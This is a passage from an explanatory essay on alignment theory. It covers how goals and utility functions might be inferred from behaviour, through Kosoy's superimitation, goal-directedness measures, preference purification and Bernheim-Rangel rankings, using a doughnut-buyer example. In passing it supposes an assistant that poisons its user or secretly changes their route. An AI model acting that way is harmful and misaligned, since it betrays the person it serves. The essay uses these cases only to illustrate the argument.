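Kosoy replied that she hopes to build one, but only after much more theoretical work and testing the assumptions on smaller models. She would also wait until other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and had refused to pause. She supports a global moratorium that would apply to her group too.

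A more basic doubt is whether theories of ideal agents apply to real ones. One critic, who spent three months studying Kosoy's theory, asks whether a better theory of ideal maximisers would have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements. Napoleon pursued his goals fairly consistently, but he probably did not resemble an ideal maximiser closely enough for the mathematical details to matter. The Napoleon comparison is a weaker objection to superimitation, which would infer a particular person's goals from their program. But the less the person resembles a maximiser, the less reliable the inferred goals would be.

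In a funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes superimitation as "one candidate approach". Kosoy and Appel, the two members of the research team, had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The application was for money to hire a third researcher, and it raised none. The team mainly works on more basic questions, such as how learning algorithms exploit structure in the world and how agents reason about their own thinking. In posts from 2025, Kosoy likewise announced papers on learning theory.

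### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid program lengths altogether. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing. When an agent makes a single choice among n actions, its goal-directedness towards a utility function U is

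max over β of the average of [ln P(a) − ln(1/n)]

where P(a) is the probability that the Boltzmann rule gives to the action the agent takes. For a series of choices, the measure adds up the terms and allows for later rewards.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting Boltzmann rule also predicts 80%, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves.

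The doughnut buyer, who chooses a doughnut over fruit on 90% of evenings, scores 0.37 for wanting doughnuts. The buyer also scores 0.37 for wanting fruit, because β can be negative, which describes someone who tends to choose the worse option. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative when β is negative. This would rule out the explanation that the buyer wants fruit by assuming that people usually pursue what they want, as Kosoy's measure already does.

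The measure also has to exclude the greedy explanation. If the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, any predictable agent gets the maximum score, whatever it does. To prevent this, Kosoy penalises complicated utility functions, while MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose which variables the function may depend on, such as where the cheese ends up. The score can be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about.

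One test of the measure used a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown into a cliff. As the agent took more random actions, its score fell towards zero. A second test used a goal area of four squares instead of one. An optimal agent's score for the true goal fell, because a larger area is easier to reach. But when the method could choose the utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to want only those. Similarly, someone who would buy from any bakery but always goes to the closest might seem to want only that one.

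A theorem in the paper shows that if an agent can affect its final goal only through an intermediate step, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the goal. For example, if the buyer could affect their supply of doughnuts only through how much money they earned, they would seem to want money at least as much as doughnuts. This makes it easier to detect that an agent has goals but harder to identify its final goal.

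### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model can give a different score.

Some of their examples concern goals that the agent can't affect. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese behaves the same as one that doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is then zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a goal is absent.

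A harder problem is deciding how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop feeling hungry. Kosoy's approach can settle some of these cases, because a complete policy includes what the mouse would do if someone swapped in a different cheese or fed the mouse first. If two descriptions would lead to the same behaviour in every situation, the choice between them depends on which is shorter, and so partly on the programming language.

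Other agents complicate matters further. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell. Game theory can model such cases, but the observer has to assume what each mouse knows about the other, and the calculations quickly become too large.

Looking inside an agent doesn't necessarily reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goals have no unique internal signature, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the tasks only involved sorting data points into categories, and a better classifier might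 have succeeded, so the result provides little evidence about the goals of agents that plan.

They accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. Someone predicting a mouse's behaviour may not need to choose between descriptions of its goal that work equally well. An assistant acting for the doughnut buyer does have to choose, because "wants doughnuts" and "wants something sweet after work" could lead it to order different things once the bakery closes down.

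## Whether people have a hidden utility function

The measures proposed by Kosoy and by MacDermott and colleagues are ways to find the utility function that best explains the behaviour of an agent, such as the doughnut buyer or a mouse. Finding one doesn't show that the buyer had a utility function before anyone applied the measure. If the buyer has one, an assistant that keeps gathering evidence is looking for something definite. If not, even complete evidence will leave some questions about the buyer's preferences open, and somebody will have to decide them.

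### Three versions of the claim

People who believe in a hidden utility function hold that a single function ranks outcomes for a person in every setting, that it stays the same long enough to act on, and that a person who picks something it ranks lower has made an error by their own standards. This claim is stronger than saying that some function fits a person's behaviour, which is always true. For the doughnut buyer, the hidden function would rank doughnuts either above or below fruit, so either buying doughnuts in the evening or refusing them a day ahead would be an error.

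The claim has three versions, which place the function in different places.

| Version | Where the function is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | In the brain, guiding choices | The brain contains several sets of values with no common aim |
| Reflective | In what the person would choose after ideal reflection | Reflection leaves conflicts, or ends in different places depending on where it starts |
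| Useful model | In an observer's description of the person | Another description works better |

*What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates the claim that people would arrive at a utility function through reflection from the claim that a utility function is a useful model of them. It calls the first claim the "CEV hypothesis", after coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Someone could arrive at a single ranking after years of thought even if their brain holds no trace of it today, so evidence against a stored utility function doesn't refute the CEV hypothesis.

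### A function stored in the brain

The case for the stored version starts from evidence that the brain represents how much value to expect from each option, and that these representations steer behaviour. They change through learning. In a standard model, temporal-difference learning, the brain compares what it expected with what it found:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value expected in situation s, r is an immediate reward signal, and s′ is the next situation. The brain adds δ to V(s). If a mouse hears a sound and then unexpectedly gets cheese with a reward of 1, δ is 1, and the mouse learns to expect something good after the sound. Dopamine activity follows δ closely. If all this learning moves the brain's estimates towards a single quantity, that quantity could be the hidden utility, and a person's mistakes would come from inaccurate estimates of it.

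Hidden utility can't easily be the reward signal itself, because friendship would then matter only as a way of producing signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them directly. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that the signals are evidence about something further, called basic value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. This explains how a person can want a doughnut, read that it contains 600 calories, and want it less. It also means that if basic value depends on healthy eating but the signals respond to sugar, years of experience may never correct a person's estimates of basic value.

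That is close to what the stored version needs. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world makes the estimates accurate. One example is Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness in a world that may contain none. An assistant could learn all of Kurt's estimates and still find nothing that they are estimates of.

The brain may also maximise more than one quantity. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that its model-based system might contain a consistent utility function, but the brain's other systems value options differently. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes economic models that treat a person as two maximisers, one far-sighted and one short-sighted. If such a model were literally true, the person would have two utility functions, and anyone claiming that people have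 a hidden utility function would need a reason to call one of them the person's own.

Defenders of a hidden utility function reply with an analogy to chess. When short of time, a chess program might give check whenever it can, and otherwise it might search ten moves ahead. The two methods often choose different moves, and some of the moves are bad, but both methods are designed to win. Habit and deliberation could likewise be two rough ways of pursuing the same goal.

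The evidence that the program has a single goal is good. Its designers wrote both methods to win, and when it has time to search, it stops giving checks that would lose the game. The equivalent evidence in people would be that deliberation keeps correcting habit in the same direction. Infante and colleagues doubt that deliberation can do this. Fast, automatic thinking evolved first, and slow thinking may mainly be used for problems that fast thinking handles badly, so there is no obvious reason to expect slow thinking to involve a separate, complete set of preferences.

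### What a person would choose after reflection

The reflective version, under which the function need not exist yet, requires that people would correct their errors if they noticed them, that their corrected preferences would satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that they would reach the same preferences whatever order they considered things in.

Kosoy supports the first step by pointing out that people recognise much of their irrational behaviour as irrational, and that learning about it changes what they do. This suggests that the behaviour doesn't reflect what they want.

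A common argument for the second step is that inconsistent people can lose money. Suppose the buyer prefers a doughnut to fruit, fruit to a pie, and a pie to a doughnut, and will pay 10 cents each time to swap what they have for something they prefer. Starting with a doughnut, they swap it for a pie, the pie for fruit, and the fruit for a doughnut, and end up where they started but 30 cents poorer. On reflection they would probably want to change at least one of these preferences. But people can avoid such losses without having a ranking. As Infante and colleagues note, someone who refuses every swap can't be exploited in this way, although what they end up with depends entirely on what they had first.

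The statistician Leonard Savage is a real example of someone who changed a choice on reflection. In a version of Allais's problem, he first made the usual pair of choices, which broke the axioms of his own theory. He then rewrote the gambles as numbered lottery tickets and saw that both choices depended on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed the choice that conflicted with this preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

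Savage's experience fits the first two steps but not the third. He settled a conflict between two inclinations by consulting a third inclination. A person who trusted a different comparison more could have reversed the other choice and been just as consistent.

### Stripping errors from choices

Behavioural economists use a version of the reflective argument when they try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges" towards better decisions, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

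In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a quantitative way to correct for distortions in people's stated preferences. They imagine a physician choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered questions about hypothetical risks. The physician fits a model to those answers in which people can treat a probability as higher or lower than it is, then removes that distortion.

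Suppose the patient said that living with a chronic illness would be exactly as good as an even chance of full health or death. Suppose also that their other answers suggest they weigh a 50% chance as if it were 42%. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, the illness is worth 0.42. The physician should then choose an operation with a 45% chance of full health and a 55% chance of death over living with the illness, although the patient's first answer implies that they would refuse it.

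Infante and colleagues ask what error the patient made. The patient knew the chance was 50%, so there was no false belief to correct. Expected utility theory predicts many choices fairly well, but people may not make those choices by calculating expected utility. If they don't, giving a 50% chance a weight of 42% is not a mistake in that calculation.

Other corrections are much harder to dispute. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest, and it is safe to assume they would prefer to pay less. Price gives a ranking of the tariffs that doesn't depend on the customer's judgement, whereas there is no comparable measure for ranking doughnuts against fruit.

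### The inner rational agent

According to Infante and colleagues, preference purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists who use this method attribute lapses of attention and self-control to the shell, and try to infer what the inner agent prefers. But they don't explain how this agent reasons, or why its reasoning should produce complete and consistent preferences.

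The paper tests the idea with the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. It then describes a hypothetical SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit is. Yet this knowledge may not determine how much health the pleasure is worth. He also feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front of the counter, and following it in such a case breaks no rule of reasoning, so even a flawless reasoner could choose cake one day and fruit the next.

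A defender of the hidden utility function could insist that a rational person must rank everything. SuperReasoner would then have to make up the preference Joe lacks, and an assistant could hardly discover that preference in Joe.

Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. He argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can conclude that he really prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer that Joe also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which of these moods reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on whether he is looking in the mirror or at the cake.

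A different reply defines purified preferences as those of an imaginary person who is consistent but otherwise as similar to the real one as possible. This definition makes no assumptions about how anyone's mind works. It gives a clear answer for someone who firmly intends to stay healthy, believes that this means eating fruit, and intends to buy cake anyway, since dropping the intention to buy cake would make them consistent. It gives no clear answer for the doughnut buyer, because changing either the evening preference or the day-ahead one would make the buyer consistent, and neither change is clearly smaller.

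### Preferences constructed when someone asks

Lichtenstein and Slovic, who found the preference reversals in their experiments with bets, came to think that people often construct a preference while answering a question, so the answer can depend on how the question is asked. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12, although both groups could leave with the same things. As with the chocolates, the students may have had no price in mind beforehand.

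The best reply is that a constructed answer need not be arbitrary. Few people have memorised 17 × 24, but anyone who works it out correctly gets 408. A person could likewise work out preferences from stable values each time someone asks. The mug experiment shows that this process can give different results, but some order usually remains among them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, who ran the experiment with social security numbers, found that people made fairly coherent choices after hearing a particular number. This evidence better supports a hidden order among similar goods than a definite price for each.

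*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats values such as health, beauty and honesty as the stable basis of people's preferences. In its model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. Sometimes this weighing fails, as when a person has to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom. They might judge neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. The paper cites experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences. An assistant that assigned a number to each country would hide this difficulty from the person choosing.

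### Committees and changing values

A person with several conflicting aims may resemble a committee. A method that looks for the goal a committee pursues most effectively would return a single answer, even though the members want different things. The right answer seems to be whatever compromise the members would reach by bargaining.

The mathematical reply is that a good compromise often does maximise something. Suppose one part of the buyer cares about pleasure and another about health, with these utilities:

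| Policy | Pleasure | Health |
|---|---|---|
| A doughnut every night | 1 | 0 |
| A doughnut on Fridays | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No doughnuts | 0 | 1 |

If the buyer settles on Fridays, they act as if maximising a weighted sum of pleasure and health, with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 on pleasure and the rest on health. More generally, when a group can also randomise between policies, any policy that can't be improved for one member without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities.

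But the compromise doesn't determine the weights. If the bakery introduces a lighter doughnut that scores 0.9 for pleasure and 0.5 for health when eaten every night, the buyer should switch if the weight on pleasure is above 1/2 and stick to Fridays if it is below. New options could also lead the two parts to bargain again and settle on different weights. And real committees often fail to reach a good compromise. A buyer who pays for a doughnut every night and then guiltily throws it away gets no pleasure and wastes money, so no sensible weights explain the behaviour.

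Changes over time raise a similar problem. A change of taste is easy to handle, because a utility function can give doughnuts a high value while the buyer enjoys them and a low one afterwards. Changes in people's views about what makes a life good are harder to handle. Suppose the buyer has a child and begins to care much more about living to 80. The utility functions from before and after rank the same choices differently, and neither has to be a mistaken version of the other. Reflection can also change people, so the values someone ends up with might depend on how they reflect.

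Defenders reply that values change slowly, because otherwise people couldn't carry out long plans, and that an assistant can use the values the person has now. This works well for tonight's shopping, but over decades an assistant that kept to today's utility function would hold the buyer to values they had abandoned, unless that function gave enough weight to the freedom to change.

### A useful model

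Most of these objections do not refute the weakest version of the claim. Infante and colleagues accept purification if it means fitting untidy choices into a convenient model, which they call regularisation. Economists who study unemployment might similarly give every job seeker one home address, although some people have two and others have none. The physician could use the figure of 0.42 without claiming that it was hidden in the patient's mind.

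However, such a model can't show that anyone made a mistake. If an economist assigns someone to the wrong one of two homes, that doesn't mean the person is mistaken about where they live. An assistant that fits a convenient function to the doughnut buyer therefore can't use that function to prove that the evening purchases are mistakes.

*New year, new research agenda post* suggests choosing between models by describing people as they want to be described. The plan is to model people's preferences, including their preferences about how they should be modelled, much as Armstrong's synthesis gives weight to meta-preferences. The buyer could then decide whether the evening or the day-ahead choices count. This works if the buyer gives the same answer at both times of day.

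Kosoy has a more basic argument for attributing utility functions to people. Asking whether an AI is aligned with someone presupposes that some outcomes are better than others by that person's standards. If people had no values, no AI could be misaligned with them, and it would make no sense to say that anyone should build a safe one. Kosoy adds that we can talk meaningfully about what a person prefers or should do only to the extent that their preferences fit the axioms, which imply a utility function.

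The first part is convincing, but it doesn't show that people have a complete ranking. An assistant that poisons the doughnut buyer is misaligned whether or not the buyer has a settled preference between doughnuts and fruit. Kosoy also defends expected utility by its record, since control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning all build on it. Kosoy asks critics to offer something better or name a concrete problem it can't solve.

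### What an assistant could infer instead

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel rank options using only the choices that a person never contradicts. One option ranks above another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the person's choices between two options conflict, those options are left unranked.

This ranking can't go in a circle as long as the person picks something from every menu. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. When all three are available, a rules out b, b rules out c, and c rules out a, so the person would pick nothing. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking can make more distinctions without sometimes ranking another available option above the one the person chose.

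To apply this to the doughnut buyer, suppose they always choose the available option with the highest value in the relevant column:

| Option | Value when choosing in the evening | Value when choosing a day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh doughnut | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Fruit | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Stale doughnut | 0.3 | −1 |

For the buyer, a fresh doughnut is better than a stale one, and fruit is better than a stale doughnut or nothing. The assistant can therefore reject a stale doughnut, and it shouldn't leave the buyer with nothing if it could supply fruit. But it can't tell whether fruit is better than a fresh doughnut, so it has no grounds for steering the buyer away from the bakery.

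An assistant could get a fuller ranking by ignoring the evening choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to exclude some choices but want a justification. Some people would say the buyer judges better from a day's distance, while others would say only someone standing in the bakery properly appreciates a doughnut. Excluding either set of choices therefore requires a normative assumption.

Another approach is to keep both columns as a set of utility functions. Because the buyer is consistent at each time of day, the comparisons on which both functions agree are exactly those in Bernheim and Rangel's ranking. A set of functions is more informative than a range of utilities for each option. The ranges for fresh doughnuts (−0.5 to 1.5) and stale doughnuts (−1 to 0.3) overlap, so they don't show that both functions rank the fresh one higher.

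A set of utility functions also lets the assistant limit its losses. Ordering fruit loses 0.5 by the evening function and nothing by the other, while ordering a fresh doughnut could lose 1.5 by the other. Fruit looks safer only if the two functions share a scale, and the buyer's choices don't fix one. If every evening value were four times as large, fruit could lose 2, and the doughnut would look safer.

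*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For a personal assistant, the standard would be what a good assistant does. Such an assistant might order what the buyer asks for, remind them once that they wanted to eat well, and never secretly change their route home. It would not have to decide first whether the buyer really prefers fruit.

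An assistant that follows norms still has to make inferences. According to the paper, judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. But the assistant can use a norm to decide what to do when its estimates conflict. For example, it could ask the buyer at midday, when they are neither hungry nor looking at a doughnut, which choices they want it to follow, and ask again a month later in case the answer has changed.
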